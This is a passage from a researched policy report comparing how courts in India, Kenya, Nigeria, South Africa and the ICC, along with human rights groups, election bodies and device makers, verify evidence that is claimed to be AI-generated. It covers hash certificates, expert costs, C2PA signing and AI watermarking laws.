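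A hash reliably shows whether a file has changed since the hash was calculated. If the tenant's expert calculates the hash of her voice note in June and the court's copy has the same hash in December, nobody has changed the file in between. But if the tenant received the note in January, the June hash does not rule out changes made from January to June. It also cannot show how the sound was produced, because a file containing a cloned voice also has a hash.

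The form accepts three named methods of calculating a hash: SHA256, SHA1 and MD5. Researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA1 hash, so a forger who prepared both files in advance could later swap them. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA256, which is also free to use, so courts could insist on it.

Suppose a tenant uses voice-cloning software to fake a threat from her landlord, sends it from a second phone and saves that number under the landlord's name. She then certifies the phone that received it. The make, model and serial number are correct, the phone was working properly and the hash matches. The expert truthfully confirms the device and the hash, and signs. Part A requires the tenant to identify the record's source only by naming the device that stored it, so she can complete the certificate truthfully even though the threat is fabricated.

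The Supreme Court recognised this separation in *Anvar*, saying that genuineness comes into question only after a party has properly produced the record. A judge could then ask an examiner for an opinion. But the 2026 order treats the hash as a way to ensure authenticity and mentions deepfakes as part of the reason for the new law, although a hash cannot reveal that a file was fake from the beginning.

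The likelihood ratio used earlier for detectors also applies to certificates. If 90 per cent of honest parties and 90 per cent of forgers file a valid certificate, the ratio is one, and the certificate should not change a judge's view of whether the voice is real. A forger who plans ahead may even find it easier to comply than an honest person who has lost her phone.

### A WhatsApp voice note in an Indian court

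Suppose the tenant lives in Lucknow and sues her landlord in 2026 for 60,000 rupees, relying mainly on the voice note in which he threatens to change the locks. The expert's fee and the examination price used below are invented.

1. **Keeping the note.** She leaves the message in the chat and makes a backup. WhatsApp does not normally store the content of messages after delivery, so she cannot rely on getting another copy from the company. A re-recording would have a different hash.

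2. **Choosing how to offer it.** She could show the judge the message on her own phone. Her lawyer worries that the landlord will dispute it and that the court will keep the phone, so she decides to file a copy on a memory stick.

3. **Part A.** She copies the file, calculates its SHA256 hash with free software and fills in the details of her phone. She ticks "Mobile" and "Owned" and signs. This takes perhaps an hour, and a lawyer or a patient relative can help. LiveLaw's *How To Fulfill Requirements Of Admissibility Of Electronic Evidence* calls this part straightforward, but describes Part B as "an uphill task".

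4. **Part B.** A private specialist charges 5,000 rupees to look at the phone, calculate the hash again and sign. Suppose her chance of winning is 10 per cent without the note and 50 per cent with it. The certificate is then worth 40 per cent of 60,000 rupees, or 24,000 rupees, so she pays.

5. **The objection to the paperwork.** The landlord says that the specialist is not an approved examiner. The judge may accept the specialist after seeing proof of training, or may require another signature. If so, the tenant can correct the defect while the hearing continues, but she pays again and may lose another day's wages.

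6. **The objection to the voice.** Once the judge admits the note, the landlord says that AI made it. The certificate has no bearing on this. The judge can question both of them and order him to produce his own phone, which may show the sent message. If he has deleted it or changed phones, its absence proves little.

7. **The examination.** The tenant can ask for a comparison of the voice and a study of both phones, and deposit the expenses. At 40,000 rupees, an examination that raised her chance from 50 to 90 per cent would again be worth 24,000 rupees, so she would do without it. A referral to the state laboratory might cost less but could mean joining the long queue there.

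8. **The ruling.** The judge decides on her testimony, his denial, the surrounding messages and whatever his phone revealed.

The tenant spent 5,000 rupees at step 4 on a signature that did not help resolve the only serious dispute in the case, and she could not afford the examination that might have settled it. For a claim below 12,500 rupees, even the signature would cost more than it was worth, because 5,000 rupees would be more than 40 per cent of the claim. She would then have to rely on the phone itself and hope that the judge followed *Khotkar*.

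### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Section 106B of Kenya's Evidence Act resembles India's old law. The party offering a copy of an electronic record needs a certificate from someone responsible for the device or activity that produced the record. The certificate doesn't have to include a hash or a part completed by an expert, so the owner of a phone can usually sign the certificate for her own messages.

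A litigant in Kenya should get a certificate for electronic evidence. In *County Assembly of Kisumu v. Kisumu County Assembly Service Board* (2015), the Court of Appeal treated the conditions in section 106B as mandatory, pointing out that people can manipulate electronic records. Section 78A, added in 2014, would on its own suggest that a missing certificate affects only the weight of the evidence, because it makes electronic messages and digital material admissible and bars courts from rejecting them merely because they are not in their original form.

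Section 84 of Nigeria's Evidence Act of 2011 has similar conditions and a similar certificate. In *Kubor v. Dickson* (2013), a dispute over an election for state governor, the Supreme Court rejected internet printouts because the party offering them had not shown that they met these conditions. Nigerian law is more flexible about how a party can show this. In *Dickson v. Sylva* (2017), the same court accepted either a certificate or oral testimony, though the judge may require testimony in addition to a certificate.

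That choice matters to a tenant in Lagos, who can tell the court that she used the phone every day, that it worked and that she made the copy herself. Testifying takes time, but she pays no fee, and the landlord's lawyer can question her about how she got the note, which isn't possible with a form. India's Supreme Court expressly refuses to accept such testimony.

Nigeria amended its Evidence Act in 2023 to cover electronic records more fully, including those stored in the cloud, and to provide for digital signatures and electronically sworn statements. A digital signature can link a contract to the person whose secret key signed it. Ordinary voice notes have no signature that a court could use to link them to a person, so the amendment does little to help someone accused of sending a threat that was faked.

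South Africa has no general certificate requirement. Under section 15 of its Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, courts cannot reject a "data message", which includes a voice note, simply because it is electronic. They also cannot reject it for not being the original if it is the best evidence the party could reasonably be expected to obtain. The judge decides how much weight to give it based on how reliably it was created, stored and sent, how well its integrity was preserved, and how its sender was identified.

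South Africa still applies its ordinary rules of evidence to electronic material. In *S v. Brown* (2015), the High Court in the Western Cape treated images from a cellphone as documents, so the prosecution had to show that they were authentic. A person can do this with testimony and, if necessary, an expert, so nobody has to pay an expert just to have evidence admitted.

In South Africa, if a company made a record in the ordinary course of business and one of its officers certifies a copy, the court must admit it and accept its contents unless someone rebuts them. Kenya's section 78A contains much the same rule. A bank can therefore prove a loan record with an employee's signature, and a customer who says the record is false has to find evidence against it. The English Post Office cases show the serious harm this can do when the organisation also holds the records that would reveal the fault.

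| | Must a private person get a certificate for a copy? | Can testimony replace it? | If the device is lost or someone else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India, under the BSA** | Yes, signed by the person in charge of the device and an expert | No, though the original phone may need no certificate | Ask the holder, then the judge. A surviving copy needs its own certificate |
| **Kenya** | Usually, without an expert | Risky, because the Court of Appeal treats the conditions as mandatory | Ask the holder to sign, or ask the judge to summon them |
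| **Nigeria** | No, if testimony proves the conditions | Yes | Call or summon someone who can describe how the device worked |
| **South Africa** | No | Not needed | Offer the best evidence reasonably available |

### Are certificates worth their cost?

With a standard form, lawyers and litigants know in advance what to bring, and a judge with no technical training can see whether it is complete. Part A costs almost nothing. It also commits the party to a particular phone and file, so she cannot quietly replace the recording later. In the California case of *Mendones*, the impossible iPhone model exposed the forgery. An Indian forger has to name a model and serial number in a signed statement, which gives the other side something specific to check.

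Certificates also protect poor defendants against careless prosecutors. The rule in *Khotkar* obliges the police to identify the source of a disc they offer as evidence, so the accused does not have to trace it. The hash in the new form lets the defence check that the laboratory and the court have the same file. In these cases the state has the staff to prepare the certificate and pays for it.

Part B, the expert's part, is much harder to justify for private litigants. Suppose 1,000 of them each pay 5,000 rupees for it, and there are serious grounds to doubt 50 of the recordings. Together they spend five million rupees, which would pay for 125 examinations at 40,000 rupees each, more than enough for all 50 doubtful recordings. Routine signatures can therefore cost more in total than examining every file in doubt, though under present law no court can collect the money from one group of litigants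 and spend it on another.

Part B adds some protection. An independent person confirms that the hash is right and may notice a wrong serial number or a file that is not on the phone, which would catch a clumsy forger. But a court clerk with free software could do most of this in a few minutes, and the form does not require the harder work that would justify an expert's fee.

The worst mistake would be to treat a certificate as settling a claim of AI fakery. A forger can get one for 5,000 rupees, and an honest tenant who can't afford it may have her genuine recording excluded. Nigeria's rule avoids that exclusion by letting her testify. South Africa's avoids it by letting the judge decide how much the missing paperwork matters, though this makes rulings less predictable.

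### Changes under discussion

None of the four statutes has a special procedure for claims that AI made an item of evidence. Most reform in India concerns storage and cost. In 2018, a committee of five judges drafted national rules for retrieving, authenticating and preserving electronic records. In *Khotkar*, the Supreme Court urged the authorities to consider giving these rules legal force, but they were drafted before voice cloning became cheap. Madhya Pradesh has since made its own electronic records rules. Khan (2026), in *Madhya Pradesh's New E-Sakshya Rules Solve Custody, Not Proof*, credits the state with a careful system for handling electronic evidence, but criticises its fee rule and an imbalance in favour of the police.

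For people with little money, the more urgent question is who pays for the expert. *Constitutional But Unfunded* (Seth and Kumari, 2026) describes the new certificate as valid in law but without funding for litigants on legal aid. The petition in the Delhi High Court for free forensic experts could change that. The judges' first impression was that being unable to present electronic evidence for lack of an expert affects a poor person's right of access to justice, according to The Siasat Daily's *HC seeks NALSA stand on free aid for needy to tender e-evidence* (2026). The court has not yet ordered anyone to pay for the experts.

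If free help covers only Part B, public money will pay for more signed forms that cannot show whether a voice was cloned. It would be better for court staff to confirm the hash for free and for experts to examine only recordings that someone has specific reasons to doubt. But a full examination of the phone takes hours instead of minutes, so a legal aid authority with a fixed budget could pay for far fewer reports.

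## Who checks material for international courts, election bodies and human rights groups?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and much of its evidence comes from places its investigators cannot safely enter. It has no equivalent of India's certificate. Under Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the judges are to consider an item's value as proof and any harm it might do to a fair trial. In practice they usually let both sides submit their evidence and assess it only at the end, according to *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026). A defence team therefore has to decide whether to pay to have a recording examined before it knows if the judges will rely on it.

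Nobody could afford to examine every piece of evidence. In July 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic, in a case with about 943 items of Facebook evidence (Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025)). Analysing the Facebook items alone would have cost about $6.6 million at $7,000 each, the low end of what private American examiners charge to analyse a recording. Many of the items were messages and screenshots, which raised a separate question of who had typed them. The judges refused to attribute a message to the account's owner without further proof.

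In *Al Hassan*, a 2024 ICC judgment about crimes in Mali, the defence disputed several prosecution videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges still found them reliable. One witness recognised some of the locations, and a specialist in matching footage to places identified the same ones. Another expert read the dates in the files' metadata, and other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court thought a matching room was not enough, but the ICC judges had several sources that supported one another.

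### A specific objection, but no burden on the accused

Article 67(1)(i) of the Rome Statute protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". If the court reversed the burden, the accused would have to prove that a video was fake. Under an onus of rebuttal, the prosecution would keep the burden in name, but the judges would treat the video as genuine unless the accused produced evidence against it. A defendant without an examiner could lose under either rule.

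The American draft Rule 901(c) requires an objector to produce evidence of fabrication, so the defence could challenge a similar rule at the ICC. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) makes a three-stage proposal that would require less of the objector. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that an item may be AI-generated or AI-altered.

1. The party offering the item explains what it is, where it came from and how people collected and stored it. That party must also disclose any AI labels or known AI enhancement, but it does not have to run every exhibit through a detector.

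2. The objector names a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata or an unexplained edit. Saying that videos can be faked is not enough, and neither is an unsupported screenshot of a detector score.

3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They might order the other side to hand over the original file and collection notes, or allow limited expert evidence. In a serious case they could give the item much less weight or exclude it.

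Dashti argues that this respects Article 67(1)(i) because the accused has to give a reason but does not have to prove it. Even if the reason is too vague, the video is not presumed genuine, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors who challenge defence evidence must also give a reason. Dashti compares the requirement with Rule 79 of the court's procedure, under which the accused must give notice of an alibi without having to prove it, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect because Rule 79 concerns defences, not evidence. A court that refused to hear the accused without an expert report would come close to breaching the treaty.

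The proposal works well when the flaw is in the file's history, because a lawyer can spot a missing original without technical help. It works less well against a good fake with no obvious flaw in its history. If someone plants a cloned voice recording on a phone before investigators seize it, the phone holds an original file with consistent metadata, and custody is unbroken after the seizure. An innocent defendant might have only a denial to offer at the second stage.

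Dashti proposes that when the prosecution controls the relevant material, the judges consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as vague. Even with that material, the defence might have nobody to interpret it, and Dashti acknowledges that the proposal cannot give every defence team equal access to experts. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

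### What the judges expect from the parties

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, all but one still sitting, between October 2022 and March 2025. Three had not come across the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of those learned it from the researchers' paperwork. Only one judge thought the court needed new rules on admissibility.

The judges differed somewhat on who should prove what. One said the party relying on a recording must prove it is real and support it with testimony in court. Another thought it inefficient to demand technical proof of every item and would ask for it only when doubt arose. A third wanted a reasonable basis for any claim of tampering, which is close to Dashti's second stage. The judges were answering general questions, and some interviews took place before today's video generators existed, so their responses to a convincing fake in a real trial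 might differ.

The judges relied heavily on lawyers to keep fakes out and to challenge suspicious material from the other side, which is reasonable if both sides can afford to do it. One judge imagined a group collecting 15,000 videos and sending 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would ask to see the rest but would not have enough people to watch them.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with an unsupported claim of fakery in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. Russia disputed a photograph that placed one of its soldiers near an artillery site in 2014. Two versions existed, one with a number on a tank and one without, and Russia also pointed to a faint halo around the soldier. He had replaced his own profile picture with the edited version, according to Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*. The judges accepted this explanation in 2022 and held that signs of "potential" fakery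 fell well short of showing that the picture was fabricated. The governments that brought the case could pay for investigators, but a village witness might not be able to find out why a photograph existed in two versions.

### Who pays for the defence's own analysis

If an accused person at the ICC cannot afford a defence, the court pays for one from a budget funded mainly by its member states. Under its regulations, it pays the reasonably necessary costs of an effective defence, including gathering evidence. The Registrar, the court's chief administrator, decides which costs qualify. The defence therefore has to pay an examiner from the same money it uses for interviews, travel and the rest of its investigation. It can ask for more, and the judges can review a refusal.

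The judges can also appoint an expert or direct the two sides to instruct one together. The defence then doesn't have to pay the expert's fee, but it still has to pay for an adviser to check the report. De Arcos Tejerizo's *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* (2023) warns that international tribunals usually lack the software and expertise to analyse digital data, and that this may lead them to treat the parties unequally.

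Vazquez Llorente (2024), in *Deepfakes in the Dock*, thought the ICC was unlikely to build and maintain its own advanced detectors. She recommended that it partner with companies and add forensic specialists to its list of experts. The prosecutor's office was already working with Microsoft. But the United States has since imposed sanctions on several ICC judges and prosecution staff. McDermott and colleagues report that the threat of more sanctions led the court to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. A court that relied on an American company's detector could lose it for the same reason.

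### Free experts for journalists and human rights groups

WITNESS has run its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023, and the analysis is free. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders can ask for help, but the service is not for private litigants such as the tenant. According to Just Security, WITNESS passes requests to specialists who donate their time and detection models. In its own description, *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, WITNESS promises timely analysis but gives no deadline and names no funder.

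In March 2026, journalists at the French news agency AFP wanted to check a video of an apparent explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa. The video reached a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil through WITNESS. A doctoral student there, Mateus de Padua Vicente, examined it frame by frame because his tool could analyse only still images. He concluded that the video was probably fake because the smoke looked too smooth and its lighting did not match the sun. The laboratory received 20 suspect videos in 2025 and had already analysed about ten with WITNESS early in 2026, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026). FAPESP, the public research foundation of São Paulo state, supports the laboratory's project on synthetic images, so Brazilian taxpayers were helping AFP check the video.

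WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives percentages for the Force's first two years but no total number of cases. Allowing for rounding, the percentages closely fit a total of 36, so there were probably 36 cases.

| | Share given by WITNESS | Cases, if the total was 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recordings | 64% | 23 |
| Videos | 31% | 11 |
| Images | 5% | 2 |
| Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results | 36% | 13 |
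| Experts also used other methods, such as metadata | 33% | 12 |

Thirty-six cases in two years would be one or two a month. The Force looks for difficult cases, so these were probably harder than average, and the failure rate does not apply to every suspicious file. But specialists were running some of the most advanced tools available.

In Mexico, journalists had two versions of a photograph, one of which showed President López Obrador with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Public detectors gave conflicting results, and one flagged the original photograph as manipulated. The Force used better tools to resolve the conflict with high confidence (anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*).

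A case from Georgia had more direct legal consequences. A detector flagged a video offered as evidence against protesters. The experts found that it was reacting to blurred areas and a red circle, which an editor had added to point out something relevant. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) also describes a supposed recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia. A linguist and native Spanish speaker studied its rhythm and grammar and helped confirm that it was authentic. The experts may have nobody who can do this for a recording in Khmer or Libyan Arabic.

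### Before a court sees the footage

Groups that document war crimes have to start work years before a trial. The Berkeley Protocol, published by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to handle online material so that a court can later use it. It gives investigators and judges a common standard, though it is not binding.

An investigator who finds a relevant video first saves the file with its web address, the surrounding page and the time of collection. She calculates a hash, stores an untouched copy and works on another. She logs everyone who handles the file. Then she tries to identify who filmed the video, and compares landmarks, shadows and weather with other sources to establish where and when. Dashti recommends that an investigator who uses a detector record the exact file, settings, software version and result,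 so that another expert can repeat the test.

None of this requires expensive equipment, but it takes a lot of time. If each of the 15,000 videos in the judge's example took half an hour, checking them all would take 7,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for about four people. Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* notes that the ICC prosecutor and Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, have also issued guidance for civil society groups. That guidance does not provide small groups with money to pay people to follow it.

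A secure-capture app does part of this work during filming. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, developed at the International Bar Association, records the time, location and nearby phone towers, calculates a hash, and then keeps a record of custody. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia leaders in the first trial to use images from the app. Vazquez Llorente, who helped set up eyeWitness, wrote in 2024 that no other ready-made tool of this kind had been successfully tested in court.

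A donor pays to train witnesses to use the app beforehand, and a court may need less expert help later. But the app cannot show whether people staged the scene, and someone has to install it before the attack. Most people film with their ordinary camera and share the footage through a messaging app, which may remove the metadata.

Free help of this kind mostly strengthens the prosecution, because the groups that collect footage are usually looking for evidence of crimes. Footage that would clear someone may remain unexamined among the videos they did not send. Wealth also affects what evidence is available. One ICC judge compared Ukraine, where people film the war daily, with Sudan, where many have no electricity, and said judges should adjust their expectations to each conflict.

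### Election courts and their deadlines

Election judges cannot wait months for an examiner. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved new AI rules on 2 March 2026, seven months before the general election (Richter, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, 2026). The rules ban publishing new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it (TSE, *Resolução nº 23.755*, 2026).

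This means judges don't have to decide whether a synthetic video is misleading, but they may still have to decide whether AI made it. The rules provide for reversing the burden of proof over irregular synthetic content, a provision that the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) lists among its concerns. They also let electoral courts make agreements with universities, which could give judges access to examiners.

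A reversed burden lets a judge act quickly without hiring anyone, but it is risky for a campaigner who posts a genuine, embarrassing recording two days before the vote. If she cannot prove in time that it is real, voters may not see it, and a ruling in her favour a week later will not help. The harm from leaving a fake online is just as hard to undo. Since 2024, the TSE has had a centre for fast removals that brings together its technical staff, prosecutors, federal police and the main internet platforms (Correio Braziliense (2026)). The public pays for most of that work, so candidates with little money can benefit too.

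Some election disputes about AI don't need an examiner. An AI version of the former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro appeared at a party convention in July 2026, and nobody disputed that it was synthetic. Kenya's 2022 presidential election did lead to a dispute over forged digital material, though not over AI. The losing side offered computer logs as proof that outsiders had tampered with the results. The Supreme Court, which has 14 days under the constitution to decide a challenge to a presidential result, ordered supervised access to the electoral commission's servers, with a report due in about two days. The judges concluded that some of the logs came from the 2017 election or were outright forgeries.

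The Kenyan court could work that fast because a public body held the originals and the judges could order it to open them. When a leaked voice recording comes from an unknown source, judges don't know whom to order to produce an original for comparison.

### A school recording and an asylum claim

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, but he had to stay away from the school, and police guarded his home after threats. Two forensic analysts eventually found signs of manipulation, and detectives linked the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, to an email account that had helped spread the recording. Police arrested Darien in late April, more than three months after the recording appeared.

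Taxpayers paid for that investigation because the recording had caused a public emergency. A pupil accused over a faked voice message would more likely face a deputy head and a hearing within days. The email trail would be cheaper to follow there too, but the school would need the account records, which it usually can't get without the police.

Asylum officials also have to judge files from people who may have fled without the originals. In *Singh and Others v. Belgium* (2012), a family who said they were Afghan Sikhs submitted emails with attached UN refugee agency documents showing that the agency had registered them as refugees in India. The Belgian authorities gave the documents no weight, partly because such papers are easy to forge. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Belgium had violated the family's rights, because the authorities could have checked with the agency's office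 in New Delhi.

That case predates generative AI, but its reasoning applies well to AI-made evidence. The family could not make a UN office answer a government's doubts, but an official could send an inquiry at almost no cost. An official cannot safely do this when the only source is the government the applicant fled, because asking about her could endanger her relatives. If the official then suspects a deepfake, he or she needs an examiner, and the applicant probably cannot pay for one.

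### When the money stops

At private American rates of $7,000 to $11,000 for each recording, the Force's 36 cases would have cost between $252,000 and $396,000. Volunteers did the work for groups that could rarely have paid, and some of their findings prevented false accusations. Some teams also updated their models to cope with background sound after receiving noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria.

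The same volunteers could not take on routine court work. A journalist needs a clear explanation she can publish, while a court may need the examiner to disclose methods, attend a hearing and answer hostile questions, perhaps years later. If only one in a thousand of the roughly 19,500 delayed forensic cases in Uttar Pradesh, India, needed this kind of analysis, that would be about 20 cases, as many as the Campinas laboratory received in all of 2025.

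WITNESS launched its first regional force, in Brazil, on 24 September 2026, ten days before the first round of the election (WITNESS's *News and Events*). It has also invited forensic experts to join the Force through an online form, *Expression of interest*. But the Force can lose volunteers when a doctoral student graduates or a company reassigns an engineer who helped in the evenings, and no one is obliged to answer the next request for analysis.

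Detectors that nobody pays to update also fall behind new generators. Anlen and Wojciak add that some free or cheap tools have become more expensive after attracting many users, which particularly hurts groups that have come to depend on them.

Stored evidence is even more vulnerable. In early 2025 the US government cut funding for a Yale University laboratory that was tracking Ukrainian children taken to Russia. After members of Congress protested, the government briefly restored the money so that the laboratory could transfer its data to Europol, the European police agency. A small group with less political support might have had to close its archive.

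Grants often last two or three years, while the *Al Hassan* judgment came more than a decade after the crimes. If a group closes in the meantime, the prosecutor may still have a copy of its footage and a matching hash, but the defence may be unable to find the person who collected the footage or search the files the group chose not to send.

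## Can phones, cameras and AI companies supply the proof instead?

Human rights groups rely on volunteers and grants to check footage after doubts arise. A phone could do some of this checking when someone records the footage, as the eyeWitness app already does for the few people who install it in advance. Phone and camera makers have started building similar features into ordinary devices, and AI companies have started marking what their products generate. The makers and buyers of those products would pay for much of the checking, and a litigant would need only free software to read the result.

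### How a device signs a file

Most of these features follow a standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard covers provenance data, the signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it. In outline, the process in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, works like this:

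1. The camera app or AI program calculates a hash of the picture.

2. It writes a list of statements about the file, such as which product made it, when, and whether AI was involved. Google's Pixel 10 phone labels an ordinary photograph as a camera capture and uses a different label if the owner edits it with generative AI, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate from an approved company links that key to the product.

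4. If someone edits the picture in compatible software, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one.

5. Later, a reader's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the certificate leads back to a company on a trusted list.

If anyone has changed a protected part of the picture since it was signed, the hashes differ and the check fails. A valid result is evidence that a particular product signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the scene was what the party says it was. Trust in the content also depends on trust in the signer, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

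Apple built a system called Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argues that other cameras sign a picture too late, after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone could change the image before it is signed. With Reference Image, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels. If the owner later wants a picture to share, Apple's servers check that signature, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Two time stamps from Apple show the earliest and latest times she could have taken it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls this the most reliable capture method yet. Gregory works for WITNESS, which has campaigned for such features for more than a decade.

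Suppose the landlord carries out his threat and the tenant photographs the new lock this way. He would struggle to claim that AI made the picture, and the time stamps might show when it was taken to within 15 minutes. She would still have to prove whose door it was and who changed the lock. She should also save the signed raw file, because once Apple has processed it, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days.

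### Marks inside the picture or sound

A watermark instead identifies material that AI made. The generator changes the pixels or sound slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice, and a decoder checks for the pattern. Since the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a C2PA record. It holds little information, often just a reference number, but a company can use that number to find the full signed record in its own files. Young and colleagues think the most dependable combination is a signed record backed up by a watermark.

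Skilled attackers can still remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of image or sound quality. They also warn that someone can add a false mark to a genuine file to make it look synthetic. Text is harder to mark because rewording can remove the pattern and a short message has little room for one. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models. Marking text might help with a forged ten-page contract, but probably not with a two-line threat.

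Access to watermark decoders is another difficulty. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people cannot use them. Companies have a reason to restrict access, since a forger with unlimited use of a decoder could keep altering a file until the watermark disappeared. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that companies would not show the public, but a small-claims court has no such investigator.

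| What a checker finds | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid camera signature | A camera or camera app of that type produced the file | Whether someone staged the scene, photographed a screen or broke the phone's security |
| A valid record of an AI edit | AI changed the file | Whether the change matters, since it may only blur a face |
| An AI company's watermark | That company's product made or changed at least part of the file | Whether the scene is real, and whether someone added the mark to discredit it |
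| No record and no mark | Nothing | Whether the file is genuine |

A missing C2PA record, like missing metadata, proves little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove these records, and most older devices never made them.

### Which devices sign, and who pays for it

| Product | What it signs | Limits |
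|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every JPEG photograph from its camera app | Needs particular security chips |
| Google Pixel 8, 9 and 10 | Video, announced in May 2026 | Only in Google's camera app |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographs from the main camera | Owner must turn it on. At launch, not available in China, and no capture in the EU |
| Ten Sony cameras | Photographs | $24.99 a year. Video only for news organisations |
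| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | Photographs | System aimed at news organisations |

The details come from Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025), Jetstream, MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, and Canon (2026). Leica also builds signing into several cameras. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and, Stout reports, has not brought it back. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but sell nothing that uses it.

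Cheap phones will probably be the last to get signing. Google's highest security rating depends on hardware that many of them lack, and Apple's system needs a specially designed sensor. The C2PA standard now lets a certificate show how secure the device is, so a maker could add signing to a basic phone and accept a lower rating. The owner could then show a judge the signature, though the other side could point to the rating. For now, a used Pixel 8 is perhaps the cheapest phone in the table, and a five-year-old phone from another maker is unlikely to have any of these features.

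Messaging apps weaken the benefit even for people with the right phone. An app that compresses a picture changes its data, so the picture no longer matches the hash in its signed record, even if that record is still attached. Sending the picture as a document usually avoids the compression, but few people would think to do that during a dispute with a landlord.

Where signing does work, the expense comes earlier and falls on other people. Manufacturers pay for the chips, certificates and servers, then recover the money from everyone who buys the device. Sony charges its users directly, at about $25 a year for a signing licence, while a private American examiner might charge $7,000 to analyse one photograph. Small charges can still add up across all buyers. If signing added one dollar to the price of a phone and one buyer in 10,000 ever needed a signed file in a dispute, buyers together would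 pay $10,000 for each file needed, about as much as a private analysis. If one in 1,000 needed one, they would pay $1,000. Buyers might also save money when the other side sees the signature and drops its objection before a dispute begins.

Brinsa expects courts to rely increasingly on the record of how a file was created, and points out that someone owns that record. A photographer with a Sony camera who stops paying can no longer digitally sign new pictures. A tenant with an old phone gets no signed photographs of her flat, while her landlord may get them simply because he bought a new phone.

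### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July gave systems already on the market more time. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, puts the extension at four months, and it ended on 2 December 2026. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

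The Act doesn't prescribe one technique. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Act also requires people who use AI to create deepfakes to disclose it, but it exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity, and a forger is unlikely to label a fake anyway.

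California has a longer timetable. As Young and colleagues set it out in January 2026, when amendments were still under discussion, the state's AI Transparency Act has three main stages:

- From August 2026, providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it.

- From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that meets recognised standards, show it to users and, where technically feasible, keep it attached.

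- From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option of adding provenance data.

The 2028 duty could do the most for people with little money, because it would cover voice recorders and basic phones as well as expensive ones, and manufacturers often sell the same model elsewhere. But they would have to wait for the new phones to reach the second-hand market. The 2027 duty addresses the data lost when files are uploaded, although it may not cover a private chat between two people. Young and colleagues also worry that platforms will display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, as if it were as reliable as a signed record.

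China and South Korea also have labelling laws in force. None of these laws sets how much weight a court should give to a mark or its absence, or requires a company to pay for a litigant's expert. They also do little about a forger who runs an open model at home that doesn't mark its output. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found in June that companies' marking of AI output was growing but still limited, and most common for images.

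### How far a signature can be trusted

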